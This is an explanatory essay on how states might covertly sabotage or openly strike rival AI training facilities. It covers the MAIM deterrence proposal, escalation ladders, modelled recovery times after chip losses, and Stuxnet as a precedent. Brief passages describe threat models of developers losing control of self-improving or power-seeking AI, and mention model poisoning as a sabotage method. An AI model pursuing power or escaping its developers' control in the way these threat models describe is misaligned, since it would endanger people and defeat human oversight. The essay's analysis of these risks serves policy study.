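# Covert and Overt Ways of Disabling Hazardous AI Training Facilities

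## What is attacked, why, and what makes an attack covert or overt

Companies train the most capable AI models in very large data centers, and some governments now regard these sites as a matter of national security. A state that believes a rival's training project threatens it can wait, sabotage the project in secret, or attack the facility openly. The best-known treatment of this choice is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its projects. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other. Critics dispute whether MAIM would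 deter anyone, but much of the later writing on the subject starts from it.

### The facility and the training run

A training facility is a data center where a developer trains large AI models. Its most valuable contents are specialized chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training a frontier model requires many thousands of advanced chips. The chips must work together as a single machine, and they need a lot of electricity and constant cooling. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power available for training and running AI models.

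A model is largely a very long list of numbers called weights. At the start of a training run, these numbers are close to random. The chips pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from what the developer wants, and adjust the weights slightly. They repeat this for weeks or months. The result is a set of files, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

An attacker may therefore target the building and its equipment, the run in progress, or the finished weights. Destroying the building does not affect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. A project also depends on things outside the building, such as its researchers, their ideas and the factories that make the chips. For this reason, Barnett and Scher count chip supply chains among the possible targets of sabotage.

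Data centers that train new models are also hard to recognize, because they can look much like those that only answer users' questions, and one site may do both. Satellite images can reveal a large data center but not what its chips are computing. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections partly so that states can spare facilities that only run consumer services.

### Two reasons for calling a project hazardous

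The state that feels threatened judges whether a facility is hazardous. Hendrycks and colleagues write that under MAIM, a state should expect an attack on its AI project if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. The belief need not be correct. They give two grounds for such a belief: the project's makers may lose control of their AI, or they may keep control and use it to dominate everyone else.

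The fear of losing control centers on AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a system that works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Developers would have to rely on safeguards designed for much weaker systems, and they could not rehearse the later stages without risking loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues consider that outcome likely if anyone starts such a process at full speed.

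An AI system could do great harm without being hostile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) stresses that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could harm people as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for example by consuming resources they need. How likely this is remains controversial. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, and a review from the same year whose author thought it hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

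The second ground assumes that everything goes well for the developer. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of success. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most respects but could not overcome their nuclear deterrents. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome those too, perhaps because AI had let it locate submarines and mobile launchers or build a missile defense that stops every warhead. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues add that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

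If a state fears an accident, evidence of the danger might persuade the project's owner to stop, because the owner is in danger too. The state's own projects may carry the same risk, which attacking the rival would not remove. If the state fears domination, the owner has much less reason to listen, because the harm would come from the project's success. Barnett and Scher argue that the United States and China could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other and still rush toward superintelligence for economic reasons, in which case the danger of losing control would remain.

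### Covert and overt: three questions

Governments and scholars use "covert" in several senses. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a guide for the US Congress, gives the official American definitions. The US military calls an operation clandestine if it conceals the activity itself, and covert if it conceals the sponsor's identity or at least lets the sponsor plausibly deny its part. US law separately defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly".

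The last few words of the statute contain two conditions, and often only one is met. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, point out that sponsorship can be apparent and still unacknowledged. Their examples include the 1961 Bay of Pigs landing, when the CIA tried to overthrow Fidel Castro with a force whose backing was obvious, and Russia's 2014 intervention in Ukraine, which the Kremlin at first denied. They call this implausible deniability, and argue that it has been common for decades and that leaders often find it useful.

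It is clearer, then, to ask separately whether the target of an attack notices the damage, whether it identifies the attacker (attribution), and whether the attacker admits the act. The table applies these three questions to four forms of attack on a training facility.

| Form of attack | Does the target notice the damage? | Does the target identify the author? | Does the author admit the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
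| Hidden degradation | No, or it takes the damage for an ordinary fault | No | No |
| Visible cyberattack | Yes | Sometimes, after an investigation | Sometimes |
| Unacknowledged strike | Yes | It knows or suspects | No |
| Declared strike | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Covert sabotage secretly degrades a project from within while the attacker stays hidden or denies involvement. Hidden degradation is the clearest case. An overt attack does visible damage, and the attacker is known and admits the act. A declared strike is always overt, but a visible cyberattack is overt only if the attacker claims responsibility. An unacknowledged strike falls between covert and overt because the damage is visible and most people may know who caused it, but the responsible government has not said so.

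The answers are less clear in practice than in the table, because a target may notice damage without recognizing an attack, or see an attack where there was none. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) describes a 2016 train derailment in India that killed 151 people. The railway minister later alluded to sabotage and the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed by Pakistan, but forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track. AI training can cause the same confusion. The outcome of a run is hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so a disappointing model is weak evidence of sabotage.

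Attribution also depends on the audience. Cormac and Aldrich note that Soviet intelligence knew about many Western operations that the Western public did not know about. Similarly, a government whose facility is attacked may know who did it long before anyone else does, and may prefer to say nothing.

Attackers can also admit responsibility to different degrees. *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (Poznansky and Perkoski, 2016) distinguishes private acknowledgment, where the attacker tells only the victim, from a public claim. Many governments do neither. According to *#SorryNotSorry*, an article on how states respond to accusations of cyber operations, they typically refuse to comment or issue a statement that stops short of a full denial. This keeps a crisis from getting worse while letting others suspect that the state may be responsible.

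Finally, whether an attack is covert or overt can change after the event, so a government that plans for secrecy cannot count on keeping it. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, was hidden at first. Later, as Poznansky and Perkoski recount, current and former American officials anonymously acknowledged responsibility for it.

### Cyber does not mean covert

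A kinetic attack destroys things physically, with missiles, drones, bombs or explosives. Whether an attack is cyber or kinetic does not determine whether it is covert or overt. For example, saboteurs have hit the Natanz plant by both means. Stuxnet was a cyber operation, while a second act of sabotage in 2021, which Rovner and colleagues attribute to Israel, used plastic explosives.

The attack on Hezbollah's pagers in September 2024 was kinetic too, and it depended entirely on secret preparation. Thousands of the devices exploded, killing at least twelve people. Rovner and colleagues see little question that Israel was responsible, and note that the Israeli prime minister presented Donald Trump with a golden pager a few months later. Cyberattackers, on the other hand, can openly identify themselves. Poznansky and Perkoski give the example of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers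 who put their own logo on the websites they broke into.

Rovner and colleagues' definition of sabotage reflects this independence. They define it as degrading a system from within by aggravating its ordinary friction, meaning the technical faults and workplace disputes that every organization has. The saboteur must get in unnoticed, but the definition does not specify how violent the act is or whether anyone admits it. On this view sabotage need not be covert, so the term "covert sabotage" is useful.

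Still, the choice of means restricts the attacker somewhat. An explosion in a data center will be noticed, although the owner may at first take it for an accident. A missile also leaves investigators more evidence than a software fault does. The choice of means affects the third question least, since a government can decline to comment on a missile as easily as on a computer virus.

### The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

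An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts from mildest to most severe. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a five-rung ladder for attacks on AI projects. They want rival powers to discuss it openly so that neither side mistakes a limited act for the start of something larger.

Espionage is the lowest level. A state spies on a developer's communications, staff and facilities to learn what the project is and how far it has come, without damaging anything. The next level is covert sabotage, which includes secret attacks that degrade a training run or make chips fail more often. The paper compares this sabotage to Stuxnet. It also puts the theft of model weights at this level, although theft leaves the owner's copy intact and most people would call it espionage.

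The third rung is overt sabotage, where the interference becomes visible. Hendrycks and colleagues list cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and the deletion of code. The fourth rung is kinetic attacks on the same kinds of target. The top rung, broader hostilities, covers large-scale attacks on many data centers and threats against assets unrelated to AI.

The order is sensible as a rough guide to severity, but different things change from one rung to the next. Visibility changes between the second and third rungs, the means change between the third and fourth, and the number and type of targets change at the top. "Overt" in this ladder means only that the target can see the interference, so a visible cyberattack counts as overt sabotage even if nobody claims it. An unclaimed explosion would sit on the same kinetic rung as a declared missile strike, although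 the two leave the victim's government in very different positions. Barnett and Scher sketch a shorter ladder that leaves out secrecy and runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning to, in more extreme cases, destroying data centers or chip supply chains.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not recommend kinetic attacks, the fourth rung. It says that some leaders may contemplate them if milder measures fail, but calls them "likely unnecessary" and urges states to improve their cyber capabilities to avoid them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the AI race, likewise reads the proposal as treating kinetic attack as a last resort. The proposal assumes that spying on and sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, but Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough to stop one. If they were not, a state determined to stop a project would resort to kinetic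 attacks sooner than the proposal suggests, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that firing missiles at a data center could create a risk of nuclear escalation.

### Preventive and pre-emptive force

A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that is about to begin, while a preventive attack uses force against a danger that the attacker expects later. Many writers use the words interchangeably, including Hendrycks and colleagues, who write of "preventive sabotage" in one place and of a facility "vulnerable to preemptive attack" in another. But preventive force is much harder to justify in law.

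An attack on a training facility would almost always be preventive. A training run injures nobody while it is under way. The feared harm occurs only if the run succeeds, the model is as capable as the rival expects, and either its makers lose control of it or their government turns it into a military advantage. Each step is uncertain when the attacker has to decide whether to act. The older cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite have the same structure: Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program.

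The closest case to an exception is an AI that is already improving itself very quickly. Rendall and colleagues think states would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's leading systems were evidently doing this. A state might then have very little time to act. Even so, it would be responding to a rapid shift in power, and it might never face an armed attack.

No preventive war has been fought over AI, so estimates of its likelihood rest on judgment. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, examines three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people can. It puts the probability of war low in absolute terms, but finds an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its own AGI monopoly than when it wants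 to prevent another's. A government protecting its monopoly would probably still describe the rival's project as hazardous, even though its main fear would be losing its lead.

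## How much time destroying computing power buys

An attack on a training facility only delays the owner, who can rebuild. The length of the delay depends on how fast the owner can replace what it lost and how well it can manage until then with what it has left.

### What an attack removes and what survives

An attack can destroy a data center's chips, its building, and its power and cooling equipment. A powered building may take longer to replace than the chips. In a financial model of data centers by Carnegie Endowment (2026), the wait for power affects returns more than energy prices or taxes do. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that an American AI data center takes about three years to go from breaking ground to a working supercomputer (quoted by the blogger stephenvantran, 2025).

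A wider attack could also reach chip factories, which are harder to replace than any data center. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes chip production as a network of specialized industries, including design software, manufacturing equipment, purified materials, memory and packaging. A shortage in one can delay the rest.

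If copies of the weights of the owner's best finished model survive elsewhere, the owner can keep using that model as long as it has some chips to run it on, so the attack mainly delays the next model. A training run in progress is more vulnerable, but developers save the partly trained model at intervals and can resume from the last copy on other chips.

An attack that destroys a developer's chips also leaves its researchers with the results of experiments they have already run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article by Denain and Wu for the research group Epoch AI, describes the run that produces a named model as the last step of a long exploration. Before that run, developers use compute to test ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

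Finally, a country has other sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. An attacker would also struggle to find every site. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sites with the computing power of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably locate sites with the equivalent of around 10,000. Finding smaller sites would take help that an attacker would not have from the country's own authorities, who can demand sales records and interview technicians.

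### A worked example

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it at once. The growth rate is assumed, but close to recent experience. If the stock just before the attack is 1, then without the attack it would be 3^t after *t* years.

If every chip the country had planned to add still arrives on schedule, its stock *t* years after the attack is 3^t − 0.9. The stock returns to its old level when 3^t = 1.9, which gives *t* = ln 1.9 / ln 3, or about 0.58 years (7 months). The country's delay relative to its original schedule also shrinks, from about four months after one year to about five weeks after two.

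If growth has to restart from the surviving tenth, the stock after t years is 0.1 × 3^t times its old level. It returns to that level when 3^t = 10, after about 2.1 years. The country stays about 2.1 years behind its original schedule for as long as the growth rate holds.

| Share of the stock destroyed | Old level returns if planned supply continues | Old level returns if growth restarts from the survivors |
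|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| 99% | 7.5 months | 4.2 years |

While supply continues, destroying more chips adds very little delay. Even if the attacker destroyed every chip in the country, the stock would return to its old level in under 8 months, the time it would normally have taken to double. If the stock triples every year, two thirds of the chips that will exist in a year, and eight ninths of those that will exist in two years, have not been made yet. Destroying existing chips does not affect these, whereas slowing production or keeping new sites from opening affects all of them.

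Most real cases would fall between the two columns. An attack on data centers alone leaves the chip factories working, often in another country, so chip deliveries could continue much as planned. But the new chips need buildings with power, and data center owners must still be willing to pay for them. If construction is delayed or funding falls short, the recovery time moves closer to the right-hand column. If chip production stops altogether, recovery could take longer than either column shows.

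The assumed growth rate matters less than whether supply continues. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, as of November 2026. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarizes an earlier Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If 90 percent of the stock were lost, recovery at 2.6-fold growth would take 8 months if supply continued and 2.4 years if growth restarted from the survivors. At 3.3-fold growth, it would take 6.5 months or 1.9 years.

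A rule of thumb from a different debate leads to a similar estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, destroying 90 percent of a country's chips would set it back one to two years, since it would be left with a tenth of its former compute.

### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

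The worked example treats compute as a single total and counts only chips. A more detailed model, built to test whether MAIM could work, estimates how long kinetic attacks would delay superintelligence in the United States or China.

The model starts from the amount of "effective compute" that the feared AI would need. Effective compute is the number of operations a developer can perform, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use them. The model then projects each country's compute, taking world growth from the *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, and national shares mainly from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the projection includes tighter limits on China's access to foreign chips. Another component converts compute into algorithmic progress. Finally,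 the model removes some of the compute, runs the projection again, and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

The three scenarios differ in scope:

- Minimal strikes hit either the largest data centers or chip production.
- Medium strikes hit both at once.
- Maximal strikes continue indefinitely. After destroying 90 percent of the stock, the attacker keeps destroying 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month.

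Minimal strikes on data centers cause little delay even when they destroy 90 percent of a country's compute because, as in the worked example, new supply soon far exceeds the loss. Strikes on chip production cause a peak delay almost ten times as long, but they work best early, before the country has installed the chips it needs. Medium strikes add little to that peak but remain effective for longer, since a country that has lost its stock depends more on future deliveries. Maximal strikes delay the project much more, because each further cut causes a longer delay when little compute remains.

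The model's estimates of the delay range from roughly one to five years, but no scenario produced more than three for an attack in the last year before superintelligence. Early attacks buy the most time, but that is also when a government has the least evidence that the rival's project is dangerous enough to justify one. By the same analysis, even an early attack would probably have to hit several dozen targets, which is hard to describe as a limited operation against a nuclear power.

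The victim can undo much of the damage by pooling its surviving compute. In the model, the government can give 90 percent of that compute, and of all later additions, to the leading developer, which uses it only for research. Suppose this developer held 10 percent of the country's compute before an attack destroyed 90 percent of the total. It would get 90 percent of the remaining 10 percent, or 9 percent of the original total, which is almost as much as it had before. It may even have more for research, since it no longer uses any to serve customers. In the model, pooling almost cancels the effect of a medium strike, and after a minimal strike on chip production alone, the leading developer can end up ahead of where it would have been without an attack.

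Pooling the surviving chips would probably be harder in practice. They might be of several types and scattered across many small sites, which would make them hard to use together for a frontier training run. The developer could still use them to run experiments, generate data or serve users it had moved off its better machines. The government would also have to take the compute from businesses that rely on it.

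### How far better algorithms make up for lost chips

Barnett (2025) distinguishes two ways to make AI more capable: using more compute and finding algorithms that use it more efficiently. After an attack on its compute, a developer would rely heavily on finding more efficient algorithms.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many tests on one scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a country that lost 90 percent of its chips and bought no more could match its pre-attack training power after about 15 months (6^t = 10, with t in years). If its remaining stock also grew threefold a year, it would need less than 10 months.

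These figures depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates, equivalent to roughly three- or fourfold a year, measure different things and that two of them are misleading. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a far higher rate for reproducing a capability that already exists, though one reader replied that this result depends on a few models whose training was unusually wasteful. A victim that still has its weights does not need to reproduce its old model, so the rate of progress at the frontier matters more to it. If that rate is only threefold a year, the 15 months become 2.1 years.

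Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in AI capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is a modest amount relative to the world's current stock of computing power, which Epoch AI puts at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Running at about 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in between nine and ten months.

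The same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He compared the models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training, with an index of their capabilities. According to IT之家's report on his essay, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. This is good evidence that developers can improve a model without a larger pretraining run, but weaker evidence that they can do so without many chips, since reinforcement learning also uses compute. IT之家 reports that McCandlish, too, says compute remains an important foundation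 for AI research and development.

The sixfold rate also comes from years when developers' compute grew every month. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms, but lists compute for experiments among the things algorithmic progress requires. A developer with a tenth of its former chips would test fewer ideas.

Losing computing power would also make some algorithmic improvements less useful to a developer. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements bring substantial gains only in large training runs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer forced back to smaller runs would lose part of the benefit of such techniques, though a tenfold cut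 in computing power is far smaller than the 100,000-fold gap in the example.

AI's growing role in research also makes the delay harder to estimate. In 2026, the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic's internal data. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI systems that do research run on chips, so an attack on compute would remove part of the workforce that finds better algorithms. The remaining human researchers would work more slowly without them. But McCandlish stresses that as AI takes over more of this research, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, IT之家 reports. A small surviving stock of chips might then be enough for rapid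 progress. No leading developer has lost most of its compute overnight, so there is no direct evidence of which effect would be larger.

### If the victim stops, or loses more than compute

The strike model assumes that the victim keeps racing and pays whatever it takes to stay on its building schedule. Its author acknowledges that private investors and insurers might refuse to pay for billion-dollar sites that a foreign power has shown it will destroy. If the government didn't replace their money, the planned supply of computing power would shrink and the delay would lengthen without any further attacks.

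The victim could also decide to stop. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument for MAIM as a prediction that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence. If the strike model is roughly right, a single round of attacks cannot prevent this for more than a few years. Preventing it for longer would require either repeated attacks or a rival that gives up because it expects them. In the second case, the delay would last as long as the rival took the threat seriously, and how quickly it could replace chips would hardly matter.

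An attack could equally convince the victim that its survival depends on winning. The model's author expects such a government to disperse its projects to hardened sites under military control and to want AI that can defeat the attacker. The months gained would then be less useful for safety research or negotiation, because both depend on some access to the rival's work.

In the model, weights, software and researchers are also unaffected. Covert sabotage might slow research more directly than destroying chips does, which could in principle add to the delay, but the model doesn't estimate by how much.

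Destroying chip factories could also slow the attacker's own AI projects, because chip production serves many countries. According to the paper that presents the model, China relies so heavily on imported chips that an attack on America's supply would badly damage its own. A government that fears losing control of AI may welcome a slowdown on both sides. But a government that fears domination needs its rival to lose more time than it does, and destroying factories that both depend on may not narrow the gap between them.

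## How covert sabotage degrades a project from within

Covert sabotage can damage a developer's software and undermine its researchers' trust in their own results, which destroying its chips would not do. It usually works by worsening problems the project already had.

### Turning ordinary faults into a weapon

Organizations can usually manage ordinary friction, but Rovner and colleagues describe how a saboteur can worsen it until output and morale suffer. The methods can be trivial. A wartime field manual from the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's forerunner, recommended misfiling essential documents and applying every regulation to the letter.

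The search for a cause often does further damage. People who cannot explain a failure start to doubt their equipment, and then one another's competence and loyalty. Managers may add security checks that slow everyone down, or punish staff who did nothing wrong. Rovner and colleagues think this lingering doubt may be as damaging as the sabotage, so a cheap operation can do serious, lasting harm. They mention a petty criminal who sabotaged British naval shipyards during the American War of Independence. Panicked officers believed they faced a much larger and better directed gang.

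Secrecy makes all this possible but also limits the damage. Saboteurs need to stay unnoticed while the effects build up, but defenders are likely to discover an operation big enough to change a rival's plans, and a smaller one may stay hidden but achieve little. Lennart Maschmeyer, one of Rovner's co-authors, has argued that cyber operations also require trade-offs among speed, intensity and control. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) contrasts this with an objection from another scholar, Jason Healey, who thinks that repeated operations can add up and that states may have achieved little so far because they were unwilling to take bigger risks.

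Rovner and colleagues conclude that sabotage works best in support of other policies. It can make another action easier, as when exploding pagers disrupted Hezbollah's communications before Israel invaded southern Lebanon. It can also add to the pressure of sanctions or diplomacy. Nuclear programs seem especially vulnerable, because they need highly specialized parts and years of political support, and most countries that started one never built a weapon. But a determined government can replace faulty parts, find new suppliers and learn from its setbacks.

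### Stuxnet

The best-known modern case is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. These centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Sanger (2012) reconstructed the operation in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* from interviews with anonymous American, European and Israeli officials.

In 2006, President George W. Bush saw few good options for stopping Iran from enriching uranium. European governments disagreed about sanctions, and his administration repeatedly concluded that air strikes would inflame the region and might not work. The CIA had been getting faulty parts and designs into Iran's program for years, with little effect. The new operation, code-named Olympic Games, had a modest aim. One participant described it as throwing "a little sand in the gears" to buy time. American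 officials also wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing Iran's enrichment plant, so they involved the Israelis in every part of the work to show them that it was having an effect.

Stuxnet made centrifuges speed up or slow down until they broke, while the control room received readings that looked normal. The first attacks, in 2008, were small. Iran's centrifuges were an old, unreliable design, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chief obstacle to Iran's nuclear effort*, bad technology had been delaying the program long before Stuxnet. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that as many as 10 percent of the machines could fail in a normal year. Some extra breakages were therefore easy to mistake for the usual trouble.

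Aanonsen recounts that managers at Natanz blamed human error. According to Sanger's sources, when a few machines failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for the cause, and they fired staff. They came to distrust their instruments so much that they posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw. Iran's reaction therefore took working machines out of service, in addition to those Stuxnet broke.

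In the summer of 2010, it became clear that a programming error had let Stuxnet spread from Natanz to computers around the world, and security experts began to study it. President Barack Obama, who had continued the operation, asked his advisers whether to end it. They could not tell how much Iran had learned, and the malware was still causing disruption, so he ordered the operation to continue. According to Sanger, a newer version then disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges running at the time.

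Albright and colleagues date the losses several months earlier. They inferred from inspection reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. They considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out a manufacturing fault. Their dates are probably more reliable, because the inspectors recorded the state of the plant at the time, while Sanger's sources recalled it later. If they are right, much of the damage came before outsiders discovered the malware.

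### How long Stuxnet delayed Iran

Sanger reports that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Ralph Langner, a German consultant who was among the first to analyze the code, also estimated two years. Katz, in *Stuxnet virus set back Iran’s nuclear program by 2 years*, quotes him as calling the attack "nearly as effective as a military strike". The Cato Institute, an American think tank that argued against renewed cyberattacks on Iran, notes that the first estimates were three to five years and that later ones fell to months. It adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

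Those two figures are running totals of Iran's production. *Iran's Uranium* (Oelrich and Barzashka, 2009) explains that 839 kg was the output from February 2007 to November 2008, measured as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is about 68 percent uranium. In its February report, the IAEA (2013) gave 8,271 kg as the total since enrichment began, of which 5,974 kg was still uranium hexafluoride. A running total can only rise, so its growth alone is not enough to determine whether Stuxnet slowed production.

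The rate of production is more informative, and it roughly tripled in four years. Iran made 171 kg in 75 days over the winter of 2008–09, or almost 70 kg a month. During the attacks of 2009 and 2010, output rose from 80 to 120 kg a month, according to Cato's account of the IAEA data. In the roughly three months before the February 2013 report, Iran added 660 kg, about 220 kg a month, and the next IAEA report recorded another 689 kg.

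Iran might still have produced more enriched uranium without Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues found that the plant stayed far below its designed output and, for part of 2010, used more raw material for each kilogram of product. Dawn quotes a follow-up report that concluded Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. Sanger told WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built far better centrifuges.

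Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence that Stuxnet had any effect "circumstantial and inconclusive" and thinks the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, her reasons are that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants and could progress quietly because the rest of the world believed it had suffered a major setback.

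A disruption of some months at one plant best fits the inspection data. The two-year figure comes partly from the government that ran the operation and depends on a guess about what Iran would have done otherwise. But the operation was also meant to restrain Israel. Arquilla, in *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?*, thinks it may have done that and gained time for diplomacy, although Iran later quadrupled its number of centrifuges.

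### Why unexplained failures can make a state give up

*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) proposes another way Stuxnet could have worked. In its formal model, sabotage only makes a project look less promising to the state that runs it, without doing any physical damage.

The model has two states. The victim runs a project that will succeed with probability *b*, which it does not know. The other state wants the project to stop. It may be skilled at secret attacks, so that one costs it little, or unskilled, so that an attack costs more than it is worth. The victim does not know which kind of opponent it faces, but believes it is an unskilled one with probability *p*. The game then runs as follows:

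1. The opponent, which knows its own skill, decides whether to attack in secret and whether to threaten sanctions.
2. The victim sees the threat but not the attack. It also receives a signal, *θ*, of how likely its project is to succeed.
3. The victim gives up or continues.
4. If it continues, any threatened sanctions take effect, and the project succeeds or fails.

Without an attack, the signal is accurate: θ = b. An attack shrinks it to θ = b / (1 + γ), where γ measures the strength of the distortion. Vićić and colleagues concentrate on the case in which both kinds of opponent threaten sanctions but only the skilled kind attacks. A signal above 1 / (1 + γ) then proves that there was no attack, because no attack could leave it so high. After a lower signal, the victim estimates its chance of success as

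pθ + (1 − p)(1 + γ)θ

The first term covers the case where the signal is accurate, and the second covers the case where an attack has shrunk the signal. Success is worth *V* to the victim, sanctions reduce its payoff by *S*, and giving up has a payoff of zero. The victim therefore gives up when it estimates its chance of success at S / V or less.

Suppose sanctions would cost the victim 30 percent of the value of success, so it continues only if it thinks its chance of success is above 30 percent. Its true chance is 40 percent, and an attack halves the signal to 20 percent (γ = 1). If the victim thinks there is a 20 percent probability that its opponent is skilled, it estimates its chance at 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 percent and gives up. If it thinks that probability is 80 percent, it estimates 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36 percent and continues. The table gives the highest true chance of success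 at which the victim would still give up.

| Victim's belief that its opponent is skilled | Gives up after an attack if its true chance is at most | Gives up without an attack if its true chance is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 100% | 30% | 15% |

Secret attacks help most when the victim does not expect them. A victim that is certain of an attack fully corrects the signal and gives up no more often than if such attacks were impossible. Yet the attacker cannot safely stop, because the victim would keep doubling a signal that was now accurate. A state that has a reputation for secret attacks but does not carry them out is worse off than if such attacks were impossible, because the victim discounts bad news even when it is true.

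The formula is somewhat too favorable to the attacker because it leaves the victim's suspicion unchanged after a bad signal, even though attacks make bad signals more common. If every value of b was equally likely beforehand, a victim that started with a suspicion of 20 percent should raise it to 33 percent. This lowers the 50 percent in the table to 45 but doesn't change the pattern.

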